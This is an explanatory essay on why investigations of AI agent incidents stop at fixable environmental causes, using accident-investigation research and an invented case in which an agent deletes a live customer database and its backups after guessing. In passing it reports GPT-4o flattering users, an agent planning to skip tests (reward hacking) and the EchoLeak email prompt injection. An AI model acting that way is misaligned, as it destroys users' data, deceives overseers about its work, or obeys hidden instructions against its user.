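# Why incident investigations of AI agents stop at fixable environmental causes

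## What an investigation of an AI agent incident covers

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Someone gives it a goal, and it plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans the next one, until the job is done or it stops to ask a question. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage files and look after servers. Sometimes an agent does damage in the process, such as deleting data that somebody needed or getting into a computer system that its user never meant it to touch. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent has led to harm, directly or indirectly. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared several and found that the EU's AI Act counts only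 harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses.

After an incident, someone at the company involved usually writes a post-mortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change. When an AI agent caused the damage, the explanation given is often a permission that was too broad, a missing sandbox (a sealed-off space where a program can run without affecting anything else), or a flaw in other software. Why the model acted as it did gets less attention. That may be a gap or a sensible choice, depending on what there was to investigate.

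### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. Its example is an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the receipts and plans the steps. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, and might forbid it to submit any expense without the user's confirmation. The tools include the expense software, which the agent needs to file the receipts. The environment is where the agent runs and the files and systems it can access.

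On its own, a model only produces text. An agent deletes a file when the model writes a delete command, the harness passes it to a tool, and the tool runs it with whatever permissions the agent holds. Those permissions often come as a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A bad command can therefore be stopped at several points. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends least privilege, which gives the agent only the access its task needs, and approval gates, which require a person to agree before the agent goes ahead.

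The harness also changes how well the model works. Liu cites a demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, improved from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test when it ran in a loop that let it work in repeated steps. With the loop, it outscored the newer GPT-4 running without one.

Anthropic and Liu both distinguish the harness from the environment. For tracing causes, it is enough to separate the model from the environment in a wide sense, meaning everything the agent acts in or through (the harness, permissions, network, other software, and the task as someone set it). An environmental cause is a condition of this wider environment without which the incident would not have happened as it did. A model-level cause passes the same test but lies in the model. It is either a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, or the training that produced it.

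### How training gives a model its dispositions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers then have it answer questions and attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can instruct the model to ask before acting, but they have no way to write that rule into the weights. The model's tendency to ask, or to continue without asking, develops through a very large number of small adjustments, and engineers cannot find it by reading the weights.

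The results can surprise the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the model promptly began flattering users. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, whose best guess was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the flattery. Scoring can also reward the wrong behavior. In reward hacking, a model earns its score by a route the designers did not intend. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers) contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code.

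Training can push towards caution as well. Anthropic puts Claude into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. The company reports that Claude checks in with its user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and presents this as an effect of the training. This is weak evidence, because it doesn't compare a model that had this training with one that did not. Still, it shows that a leading developer thinks training can change whether a model asks or guesses.

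An agent's behavior depends on more than its model's weights. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, notes that the same model can behave very differently depending on its prompts, tools and memory. An investigator therefore cannot infer a model's disposition from a single incident.

### What goes into a post-mortem

Much of the software industry follows Google's published practice. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to stop it happening again. Google's *Example Postmortem* shows the form with a made-up outage, in which a newly discovered Shakespeare sonnet sends readers rushing to a Shakespeare search service and the service goes down for 66 minutes. The document gives an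 almost minute-by-minute timeline and lists nine repairs, each with a type and a named owner. Five of the repairs also have a bug-tracking number.

The sonnet case also shows the difference between a trigger and a root cause. The trigger was the sudden rush of traffic. The root cause was a leak already in the software, which used up a little of the system's resources every time a search failed, combined with a load heavy enough for the leak to matter. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of post-mortems from 2010 to 2017, makes the same distinction for real outages. The most common trigger was the release of a new version of a program, at 37%, but the fault that came with the release explains such an outage better than the release itself does. The most common root-cause categories were faulty software, at about 41%, and failures in the development process, at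 about 20%.

"Root cause" is a less exact term than it sounds. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) begins by noting that the agency itself had several definitions in use. In its example, the lights go out. The proximate cause is a blown fuse, and the intermediate cause is a short circuit. The root cause is organisational. There was too little money for maintenance, so nobody looked after the wiring. If only the fuse is replaced, similar failures will occur elsewhere. NASA expects an accident to have several root causes, whereas the US Department of Energy's *Assessment And Reporting Guidance* has the investigator select one, the cause whose correction will prevent a recurrence and have the widest effect.

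"Contributing factor" is worse, since it has two nearly opposite meanings. NASA's rules for investigating mishaps (2017) define it as something that may have contributed to the accident but whose removal would not, by itself, have prevented it. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends the term as a replacement for "root cause" and accepts that correcting any single contributing factor may sometimes have been enough to prevent the incident. The safest test is the one behind NASA's definitions, which counts a condition as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

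### An invented incident with six links

In an invented case, a small online shop uses an agent to look after its servers. The main disk is nearly full, so an engineer asks the agent to free up space by clearing out the old stuff. The agent lists what is on the disk and finds a large database called "customers_2023". The shop named the database for the year it was set up, and it holds every current customer. The agent takes the name to mean that the data is out of date, deletes the database, and reports that it has freed 400 gigabytes. It also deletes the nightly backups, which were in the same folder.

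| Link | Kind | What might have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's token allowed it to delete anything on the server | Environmental | With access to logs and temporary files only, the delete command fails |
| 2. The harness ran deletions without asking for confirmation | Environmental | The engineer sees the database's name and refuses |
| 3. The shop had no separate backup | Environmental | The agent still deletes the database, but the shop restores it |
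| 4. The instruction did not say what counted as old | Environmental | Told to delete only last year's logs, the agent leaves the database alone |
| 5. The agent guessed from the name and did not check | Model-level | A look at recent activity shows that the database is in use |
| 6. Training had rewarded finishing the task more than stopping to ask | Model-level | A model with a stronger habit of checking is less likely to guess |

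All six links plausibly pass NASA's test, because removing any one of them might have saved the data. A confirmation prompt could still have failed, since a tired engineer can click through it, and Anthropic notes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. A separate backup would have prevented the loss but not the deletion. The sixth link acted only through the fifth, by making a guess more likely.

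Calling the fifth link model-level is also provisional, because a single guess doesn't establish that the model is disposed to guess. If the shop's harness included an instruction not to bother staff with questions, the environment contributed to the guess. Separating the model's contribution from the harness's requires experiments, such as rerunning the incident without that instruction.

A real incident at Google that involved no AI is a useful comparison. Google had a program that wiped the disks of machines due for retirement. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, in a later handbook, engineers ran the program a second time on a rack it had already wiped, so its list of machines came back empty. Another part of the software treated the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes the program had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Like the shop's agent, the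 program had too much reach and too few checks. But nothing in the Google incident corresponded to links 5 and 6. The program followed its code, and an engineer could identify the faulty line. The shop's engineers can't find the step that led from "old stuff" to the customer database by searching their code.

### Three groups of factors

Ezell and colleagues, at Harvard and the Centre for the Governance of AI, offer the most detailed scheme for sorting causes like these. They adapted this three-group scheme from the study of human error in fields such as aviation.

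System factors are choices in building the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the researchers' term for much of the harness). Contextual factors are specific to the job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it encountered. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent then did, such as failing to notice something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out the choice badly. The researchers use this term for observable failures, from which an investigator can form hypotheses, and do not assume a human-like mind behind them.

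In the invented case the broad token and the vague instruction are contextual factors. The missing confirmation step is a system factor, and so is the training. The guess is a cognitive error: the agent drew a conclusion from too little information. The missing backup fits less neatly, because the scheme deals mostly with how an agent comes to fail and has no entry for how its victims recover. (The researchers say themselves that their list is incomplete.)

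In this scheme cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. "The agent misread the instruction" therefore still needs an explanation, which may lie in the wording of the task, in the training, or in both. System factors can belong to either the environment or the model. A missing confirmation step and a badly chosen training reward both count as system factors, but the shop can add a confirmation step in an afternoon, while only the model's developer can change the reward. An investigator who writes only "system factor" has not said whether the environment or the model needs work. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes how this choice affects the remedy, since blaming the model points towards further training, while blaming the harness points towards redesigning it.

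Even a well-documented case can leave the cognitive cause unknown. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be a mistake, meaning harm the model caused without recognising it. The second would be misalignment, meaning an action the model took despite recognising that it went against what its user or developer wanted. These failures need different repairs to the model, but a patch that blocks the email works equally well against both.

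### Why stop at the third link?

The shop's post-mortem would probably recommend restricting the token, adding a confirmation step, and moving the backups to another server. These are good repairs, and the shop could finish them within a week. The post-mortem might mention the vague instruction in a sentence. It would probably describe the guess only as "the agent misinterpreted the request", and it would not mention the training at all. Meanwhile, the developer's other customers would still be using the same model, with the same tendency to guess.

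Reports tend to end at the first three links, and one explanation is that they are right to. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt agent incidents, ran five models through them, and found that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task, not on the model. That is serious evidence for starting with the environment, but it doesn't rule out the models as a cause, because swapping one for another will change little if all five share a disposition. The same study lists as one cause of the harm that the agents took the most direct path they knew, which sounds much like link 5.

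No known study has counted how often reports on AI incidents stop before reaching causes in the model, so the evidence for this pattern comes from individual cases. The explanations come largely from industries that have investigated accidents for much longer. Researchers there have studied stop rules, which are the stated or unstated criteria investigators use to decide when to stop looking for causes.

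## How investigators decide where to stop asking why

Investigators have to choose where to stop asking why, because every answer can prompt another "why?" The shop in the invented case lost its customer data because it kept no separate backup. Nobody had got round to setting one up because the company was small and busy. An investigator can trace the agent's guess back in the same way, to its training, to the rewards its developer chose, and to the customers who like agents that finish the job. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, point out that an accident has, at least in theory, an infinite number of causes.

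### Rasmussen's three conditions

In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described how investigators decide where to stop looking for causes. According to Cedergren and Petersen's summary, investigators typically stop when missing information prevents them from following the causal path further, when they find a familiar, abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when a cure is available.

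Whether a cause seems familiar depends on the audience. Rasmussen's example, which The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026) retells for scuba divers, is a house fire. Where people live in wooden houses with open wiring, everyone accepts "a short circuit caused the fire" as an explanation. People who live in brick houses would still ask why the short circuit started a fire, because it normally just blows a fuse.

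Rasmussen had noticed some years earlier that available cures influence where investigators stop. In *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, Leplat and Rasmussen (1984) observed that investigators typically take a component's failure as the cause if the component is easy to replace. They look further back, to the part's design or manufacture, only if special circumstances call for it. The blown fuse in NASA's example is such a component. Leplat and Rasmussen consider how far back to go a practical judgement that depends on the purpose of the analysis.

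### Relief, convenience and the choice of events

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, gives a longer and less flattering list of reasons in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*. Investigators may stop because they have reached the end of a list of standard categories, because they have run out of time or money, because the explanation is politically convenient, or because going further would lead to uncomfortable findings. They may also stop because having an explanation makes them feel better, an idea Hollnagel borrows from Nietzsche, who thought that people find the unknown frightening and prefer any explanation to none. Most investigators state their stop rule vaguely or not at all, so a reader can't tell which of these reasons ended the search.

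Hollnagel also says that a cause is acceptable when it fits the current norms for explanations, points to a known part of the system, and can be addressed at a reasonable cost. The shop's over-broad token meets all three conditions, while "the model is somewhat too inclined to guess" arguably meets none of them.

Hollnagel doesn't treat every early stop as a failing, because investigators have to trade thoroughness against efficiency. In his terms, a thorough investigator continues until more work would improve the result only marginally, while an efficient one accepts the first explanation that is good enough. An organisation that spends too long on one accident may face another before it has responded to the first. After the blackout in the United States on August 14, 2003, it soon became clear that establishing the cause with certainty might take months, and one commentator worried that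 Congress would try to fix the grid before anyone knew why it had failed.

Investigators choose which facts to establish and which of them to call the cause. But whether a narrower token would have saved the shop's data is a question of fact, and so is whether a more cautious model would have checked first. Hollnagel therefore goes further than he needs to when he concludes that the "true cause" of an accident is a meaningless idea and that investigators construct causes instead of finding them.

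An investigator who describes an accident as a chain of events has to choose which events to include and which conditions explain how one led to the next. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that, apart from the physical events immediately before the loss, both choices are subjective.

Her later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, has a good example of the first choice. In 1994 American forces shot down a US Army helicopter over the no-fly zone in Iraq. According to the official report, the helicopter's pilots had not changed to the radio frequency required in the zone, which makes them look partly at fault. An independent account includes an earlier event, the American commander's decision to exempt helicopters from that rule, so the pilots were following orders. The shop's agent could look careless in the same way to an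 investigator who missed the instruction in its harness not to bother the staff.

For the second choice, Leveson uses the crash of an American Airlines plane near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer took "R" to mean a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events. But Leveson lists seven ways to explain the step from the request to the wrong entry:

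- The pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path.
- The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The chart and the computer used different codes for Rozo.
- The computer did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- The airline had not trained its crews to expect duplicate codes.
- The company that supplied both the charts and the computer's data had not told airlines that the two differed.
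- No single international standard covered such databases.

Each of these fully explains the sequence, and Leveson thinks that choosing one may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash. She would have the report include all seven. Similarly, in the shop's case, the engineer's wording, the harness, the agent's habit of guessing, or the training behind that habit could explain how "clear out the old stuff" led to the deletion of "customers_2023".

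### What investigators bring with them

Organisations try to make these choices less personal by giving investigators a manual. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight such manuals by their accident models, their scope and the activities that make up an investigation. A manual's accident model is its assumptions about how factors combine to cause or prevent an accident, and its scope is the kinds of factor it covers.

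All eight manuals used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several causes can combine but the investigator still traces effects back to causes along a line. The factors they considered were generally people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators find reflect the model's assumptions, which is what the paper's title refers to. Each cause then typically became a specific problem for somebody to fix, which the researchers call "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix".

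*Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, describes two methods that illustrate this effect. In barrier analysis, the investigator identifies a hazard and the barriers that should have contained it. In the shop's case, the investigator would find the broad token, the missing confirmation step and perhaps the missing backup, but would have no reason to ask why the agent tried to delete a live database. In change analysis, the investigator compares the accident with what happened before or what people expected. If the agent had cleaned the same disk every month without trouble, and the shop had switched to a new model the week before the accident, change analysis would lead the investigator straight to the model.

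Hollnagel and Speziali listed 21 accident investigation methods and concluded that such methods typically lag behind technology by 20 years or more, because people revise them only when they fail to explain a new type of accident. If that holds for AI agents, investigators will be using methods made for ordinary software for some time.

The accepted cause of an accident can also change long after the event. Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod, in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* (2019), compare two reports on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1986, the group mainly blamed the operators' errors and rule violations. In 1992, it gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods, and to how the control room presented safety information. Hollnagel and Macleod offer this as a case of investigators finding what they look for,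 though the group may also have learned more about the reactor in those six years.

Cedergren and Petersen have the best data on where investigators focus their attention. They studied all 35 railway accident reports that the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries published in 2008 and 2009, excluding trams, subways and thematic reports. (An earlier conference paper, *Learning from accident investigations*, names the countries as Sweden, Norway and Denmark.) From the analysis section of each report, they took every sentence that stated or implied a cause and classified it as micro (equipment, physical processes and the actions of staff), meso (the company and its management) or macro (regulators, associations and government).

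| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average length in pages | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median number of causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Micro level | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Meso level | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Macro level | 4% | 5% | 3% |

A long post-mortem can cover as narrow a range of causes as a short one. Board A's typical report gave thirteen times as many causes as board C's, but the boards divided their causes among the three levels in nearly the same proportions.

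Cedergren and Petersen also interviewed two people from each board. Most of the investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, as train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic managers, and no board had a specialist in regulation or government. The researchers conclude that investigators tend to focus on their own areas of expertise. This explanation fits the pattern, but six interviews can't establish it. The percentages alone don't prove a bias either, because nobody knows the correct proportions. Perhaps about 70% of the causes do lie at the micro level. The researchers reply that failures there are often symptoms of problems at higher levels.

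They found much the same proportions at boards A and B, which used formal investigation methods, as at board C, which used no specific method. So a method may matter less than Lundberg and colleagues' study of manuals suggests. The two studies are compatible if investigators start from similar assumptions with or without a manual, though neither study tested this. Work pressure may also weaken a method's influence. In *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) argue that even organisations with excellent safety records, such as air traffic control providers, systematically miss some issues in their investigations, either because their methods have gaps or because people are under work pressure when they use them.

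None of this research looked at AI, and the railway levels don't correspond to environment and model. The point about expertise may still carry over. Software engineers will usually investigate an incident like the shop's. They know a lot about tokens and backups, but few have trained a model.

### Where each rule stops in the shop

An investigator who works backwards from the shop's loss first finds the missing backup, then the token and the missing confirmation step, which let the delete command through. After that, the investigator reaches the agent's guess, the vague instruction behind it, and the training. The same order applies to other incidents because safeguards stand between a model's decision and the harm.

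| Reason to stop | Where the shop's search ends | Why there |
|---|---|---|
| A cure is available | The missing backup | It is the first link back from the loss, and the shop knows how to fix it |
| A familiar fault explains the event | The broad token | Engineers have seen this many times |
| Information runs out | The agent's guess | The shop has logs of what the agent did, but no records of its training |
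| The list of categories ends | "Configuration error", meaning the token and the missing confirmation step | The shop's form has no entry for a model's behavior |
| The explanation brings relief | The broad token | The engineers can narrow it and feel safe again |
| The answer is convenient | The agent's guess, if the writer was responsible for the backups | It draws attention away from the staff |
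| Time runs out | Probably the backup, the token and the confirmation step | These are what the engineers can establish in the first day or two |
| Further work would add little | The guess and what prompted it, with the training left to the developer | The shop can still change its instructions and its harness, but it can't change the training |

A real team would follow several of these rules at once and would probably list three or four repairs instead of stopping at the backup. Still, most of the rules end the search before it reaches the model, and a team looking for a convenient answer may get that far but then blame the agent and investigate no further.

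Rasmussen's conditions explain much of this. An engineer can learn from the server's logs which token the agent used, and can confirm within the hour that a narrower one would have blocked the command. The broad token is a familiar fault because it breaks the rule of least privilege, which engineers already accept. A new token takes minutes to issue. The engineer therefore has the information, a familiar abnormality and a cure on the first day, and has little reason to continue.

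The guess meets all three conditions less easily. The logs may contain a sentence in which the agent calls the database out of date, but one guess doesn't show that the agent tends to guess. The shop has no standard for how often an agent should stop and ask, so it can't easily call one guess abnormal. The fix is up to the developer, who would have to retrain the model and test it on many tasks to see whether the habit had changed. The developer also has the training records and may have seen similar guesses, so its investigation could go much further than the shop's under the same three conditions.

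This theory is difficult to borrow from industry, because the usual complaint there is nearly the reverse. When Leveson analysed aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the reports stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators, without explaining why the operators had made their errors. Her book cites Rasmussen's explanation that investigators find it hard to continue backtracking "through" a human. In the shop, the model does the operator's job, so this evidence suggests that investigators would stop at the model, and in a sense they do. Like "pilot error", "the agent misinterpreted the request" describes the act without explaining it. But while an airline can at least retrain its pilot, the shop can do little about the model except replace it, so it fixes the token and the backups instead.

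### When stopping is defensible

One could reply that every investigation must stop somewhere, and that the shop's engineers chose a sensible place. Leplat and Rasmussen offer some support. They proposed that analysts spend less effort on past causes and look for points where a change would break the sequence of events. In one of their examples, a lorry driver's usual vehicle has broken down, and the replacement has faulty brakes and too heavy a load. A closed road forces a detour, and the driver loses control on an unexpectedly steep slope and hits a wall. A change at any of several points would have prevented the crash, whatever the reason for the bad brakes. By this standard, the token is a good place to stop.

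The reply also applies to anyone who thinks an investigation is complete once it has traced the incident to the model. The model's tendency to guess has causes too, so stopping there is no more natural than stopping at the token.

But Leplat and Rasmussen saw a problem with their own proposal. After a single accident, it is easy to think of changes that would have prevented it, and many of them would help only in that case. They suggested overlaying the diagrams of similar accidents and keeping the changes that work repeatedly. Suppose ten companies use the same model and it guesses wrongly in each, deleting a database in one and a mail archive in another. Narrow tokens might have prevented most of these losses, but each company would have to narrow its own. One change to how the model handles vague instructions might have prevented just as many, though nobody could learn this from the shop's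 post-mortem alone.

Stopping is hard to defend when investigators already have evidence that the same fault could cause harm again despite their repair. *Engineering a Safer World* describes such a case. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed, taking the control cables with it, but the pilot landed safely. Investigators from two US government agencies recommended design changes, as did engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead attributed the incident entirely to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to keep handlers from forcing it. But the incident had already shown that the door could look properly closed when it wasn't, and that the cockpit warning system could fail. In March 1974, a cargo door opened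 on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator ordered changes to every DC-10 only after this second accident.

A model is a manufactured product, like the door in this case and unlike the baggage handler. The case therefore gives limited support for repairing the environment, even though the handler was the operator and the fault lay in the equipment around him.

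A fault that investigators mention but don't list as a cause may go unfixed. Before a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, incidents with the same type of aircraft had exposed a problem in its flight control software, and a modification was available. According to Leveson's book, nobody had labelled the problem a "cause" of those incidents, so the modification was recommended but not required. The airline put it off until the computers next needed repair, and 264 people died in the crash. If a post-mortem describes an agent's guess in its timeline but leaves it off the list of causes, the guessing could also go uncorrected.

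To defend where they stopped, investigators need to give a reason that readers can check. The Human Diver suggests that reports name the point where the investigation stopped and explain why. Hollnagel and Speziali's study adds questions for judging how deep an investigation should go, such as whether anything similar has happened before and whether the consequences were in proportion to the event that started them. For example, a routine request to free up disk space that leads to the loss of every customer record is a good candidate for more effort than usual.

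The reason for stopping also depends on who is investigating. The shop wants to avoid losing its data again. Once it has fixed the token, the confirmation step and the backups, finding out whether its own instruction not to bother the staff caused the guess could still change what it does, and it can test that easily. After that, it can reasonably write that it had no access to the model's training, and send the developer its logs. The developer is responsible for the same model at every other customer, so it has a different purpose and can't give the shop's reason for stopping.

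## Why findings follow the repairs that are available

Rasmussen's point about available cures was an observation about how people explain accidents. Twenty years later, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden about how they did their jobs for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). They found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which the investigator could find a remedy that was practical at the time. If companies investigate AI agent incidents in the same way, the causes they list in a post-mortem depend partly on which repairs they know how to make.

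### What the investigators described

The 22 investigators came from road and rail transport, shipping, nuclear power, health care and workplace safety. The researchers treated "what you find is what you fix", the principle from their study of manuals, as an ideal and compared the investigators' accounts with it. According to Hutchinson's summary, also titled *What you find is not always what you fix*, the investigators believed they followed this ideal but described a dozen constraints that led them away from it.

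Several constraints limited what investigators could find. They ran short of time and money, or did not know enough about the work they were examining. They struggled to speak to everyone involved, particularly people outside their own company. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to investigate their part in an accident. The shop's engineers would face some of the same constraints, since the people who trained the model work for another company.

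Investigators also favoured repairs that were easy to understand, that had worked before and whose effect they could measure. They tended to choose what was easiest to change, often inside their own organisation, and sometimes proposed a cheap remedy while waiting for a better one. In some cases the organisation was already considering the repair before the accident, and the report just supported it. Hutchinson notes the researchers' concern that habitually choosing familiar remedies may keep investigators from trying more complicated ones that might solve the problem.

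Some investigators stopped once they had described the chain of events, some after tracing factors three steps back from the accident, and some once they had about five repairs. The Human Diver reports that the most common answer was a version of the preventable-cause rule, in which the analysis ends at a level where the investigator can devise a remedy. The five-repair rule could have much the same effect. The shop's engineers could reach five with a narrower token, a confirmation step, a separate backup, an alert for large deletions and a better name for the database, without discussing why the agent guessed.

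The Human Diver also describes a construction company whose client often pressured it, which led to errors and accidents. The company's incident reports never mentioned the client. This is only an anecdote, but the reports probably left the client out because a contractor can retrain its own crew and can't issue corrective actions to a paying customer.

Interviews with 22 people can show that these constraints exist, but not how often they change a report. Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues (2010) surveyed 108 Swedish investigators for *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, and a majority thought their investigations were free from pressure to go in a particular direction. This is some evidence against the idea that bosses dictate the findings. It is weaker evidence against the preventable-cause rule, because an investigator under no pressure may still stop at a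 cause with a known cure. The survey also found that investigators spent comparatively little time on recommending repairs and generally had little support for it, which gives them a reason to choose a familiar repair.

None of the 22 investigators blamed their methods, and the researchers doubted that more thorough methods would remove most of the constraints. The UK's National Health Service has recently replaced root cause analysis with methods that cover the whole system of care. Challinor and Berzins (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, write that nobody yet knows whether the change will improve learning or care.

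Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, as quoted by Hutchinson, warned "against believing in the rationality – but not the sensibility" of the investigation process. It is sensible for investigators to choose a repair that somebody will actually carry out, but it is a mistake to read the resulting report as a full list of what caused the accident.

### Proposals that the recipient will accept

An investigator can recommend a repair, but someone else usually has to pay for it. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) studied how investigators deal with this in *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then what?"). They reused the 22 interviews, added three with air traffic control investigators, and held nine group discussions with 32 participants. They also published the part on resistance in English, as *Strategies for dealing with resistance to recommendations from accident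 investigations*.

The Swedish report states that investigators chose repairs based partly on which causes had mattered most and partly on how easily they could find a concrete proposal. Recipients resisted proposals because they had no money, gave safety a low priority, ignored the legal minimum or wanted better reasons. The researchers counted 18 strategies that investigators used in response. Some investigators demanded a repair whatever it cost, or repeated an expensive proposal in one report after another in the hope that the recipient would eventually accept it. Others left out or weakened proposals that they expected to fail. In one case, investigators thought the evidence justified a speed limit of 30 km/h through a whole town, but they expected drivers to reject it, so they proposed the limit for a shorter stretch of road.

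Each such compromise may be reasonable, but together they distort the record. Lundberg and colleagues warn that factors nobody investigates or repairs do not show up in accident statistics the way other factors do. A later reader could easily conclude that those factors were rare.

Still, there are good reasons to insist on concrete repairs. One maritime investigator asked how anyone would know what to do with a recommendation to improve the "safety culture" if nobody knew exactly what the term meant. A post-mortem that recommends making the model more careful has the same defect, because it records a worry without giving anyone something specific to do.

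One example from the group discussions was medicine packages in Sweden, which can look almost identical. A package with 100,000 units of a drug may differ from one with 10,000 only by an extra zero, and a nurse in a hurry may skip the usual check of the label. Hospital staff had found their own remedies, such as arranging the shelves a certain way or ordering from different suppliers so that the packages looked different. These remedies help only one hospital, and only until someone who doesn't know about them places an order. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the packages themselves need to change, and that manufacturers need better feedback about the risks. The shop's position is close to the hospital's, with the model's developer in the role of the manufacturer.

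### What hospitals recommend

Hospitals provide numbers that the interviews can't. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 root cause analyses that one American teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. Of these, 106 proposed repairs, 499 in total. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages match 499.)

| Type of repair | Number | Share |
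|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Change to a process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reminder of an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Change to a policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling of staff | 34 | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Change to computer systems | 23 | 4.6% |
| Contact with a third party | 5 | 1.0% |
| All other types | 95 | 19.0% |

In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators wrote that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective as written and partly blamed human error. They proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two staff meetings. The hospital had 25 cases of objects left inside patients over eight years and analysed every one. Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repeat events to the type and quality of the repairs. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not compare the hospital with one that made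 better repairs.

Other hospitals show similar results. In *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) reviewed 11 studies, including Kellogg's, and extracted 4,579 recommendations from them. Training was again the most common type, at 27%. Fewer than 7% of the recommendations they could rank were "strong", meaning they depended little on people changing their behavior. None of the 11 studies described a method for getting from causes to recommendations. Lea and colleagues suggest that internal investigations may focus on what hospitals think they can change, citing the Swedish interviews.

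Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, classified causes as well as repairs in 300 investigations from 56 Australian health services. Of the cause classifications, 47% concerned people, including staff decisions and communication within teams, and only 19% concerned the organisation. In almost every report, the investigators stated that they had taken a systems approach.

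Their figures also bear on whether investigators drop causes that lack a repair. Of the 300 reports, 70 named no contributing factor, 42 made no recommendation, and 29 had neither. So 41 reports recommended repairs without naming any contributing factor, while only 13 named a factor and recommended nothing. This difference could arise because investigators leave out causes they can't repair, or because hospitals can always find something to recommend, such as a training session. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because they count whole reports, and a report with three causes and one repair counts as having both.

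Like the aerospace reports that Leveson analysed, the hospital reports tend to attribute incidents to people, whereas investigations of AI incidents tend to attribute them to the agent's environment. The available repairs can also explain the hospital findings, because a hospital can schedule a training session for next week but needs a budget and a supplier to get new equipment.

This explanation is neat but perhaps too flexible, because one can call almost any repair the available one after the fact. None of the hospital studies recorded which repairs were available. Bowditch and colleagues offer another reason, which is that clinicians dominate the investigating teams and often lack training in the study of human error. The hospital evidence is consistent with the Swedish interviews but doesn't independently confirm them.

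### How software teams turn causes into tasks

Software companies have a stricter system for repairs than these hospitals seem to have had. In Google's example post-mortem, each repair has an owner. Google's later handbook on reliability says each repair, or "action item", should also have a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state. The handbook criticises a bad example for using verbs such as "improve", which leave it unclear when the work is done, and for proposing to make humans less error-prone. It also warns that teams often forget repairs they don't formally track.

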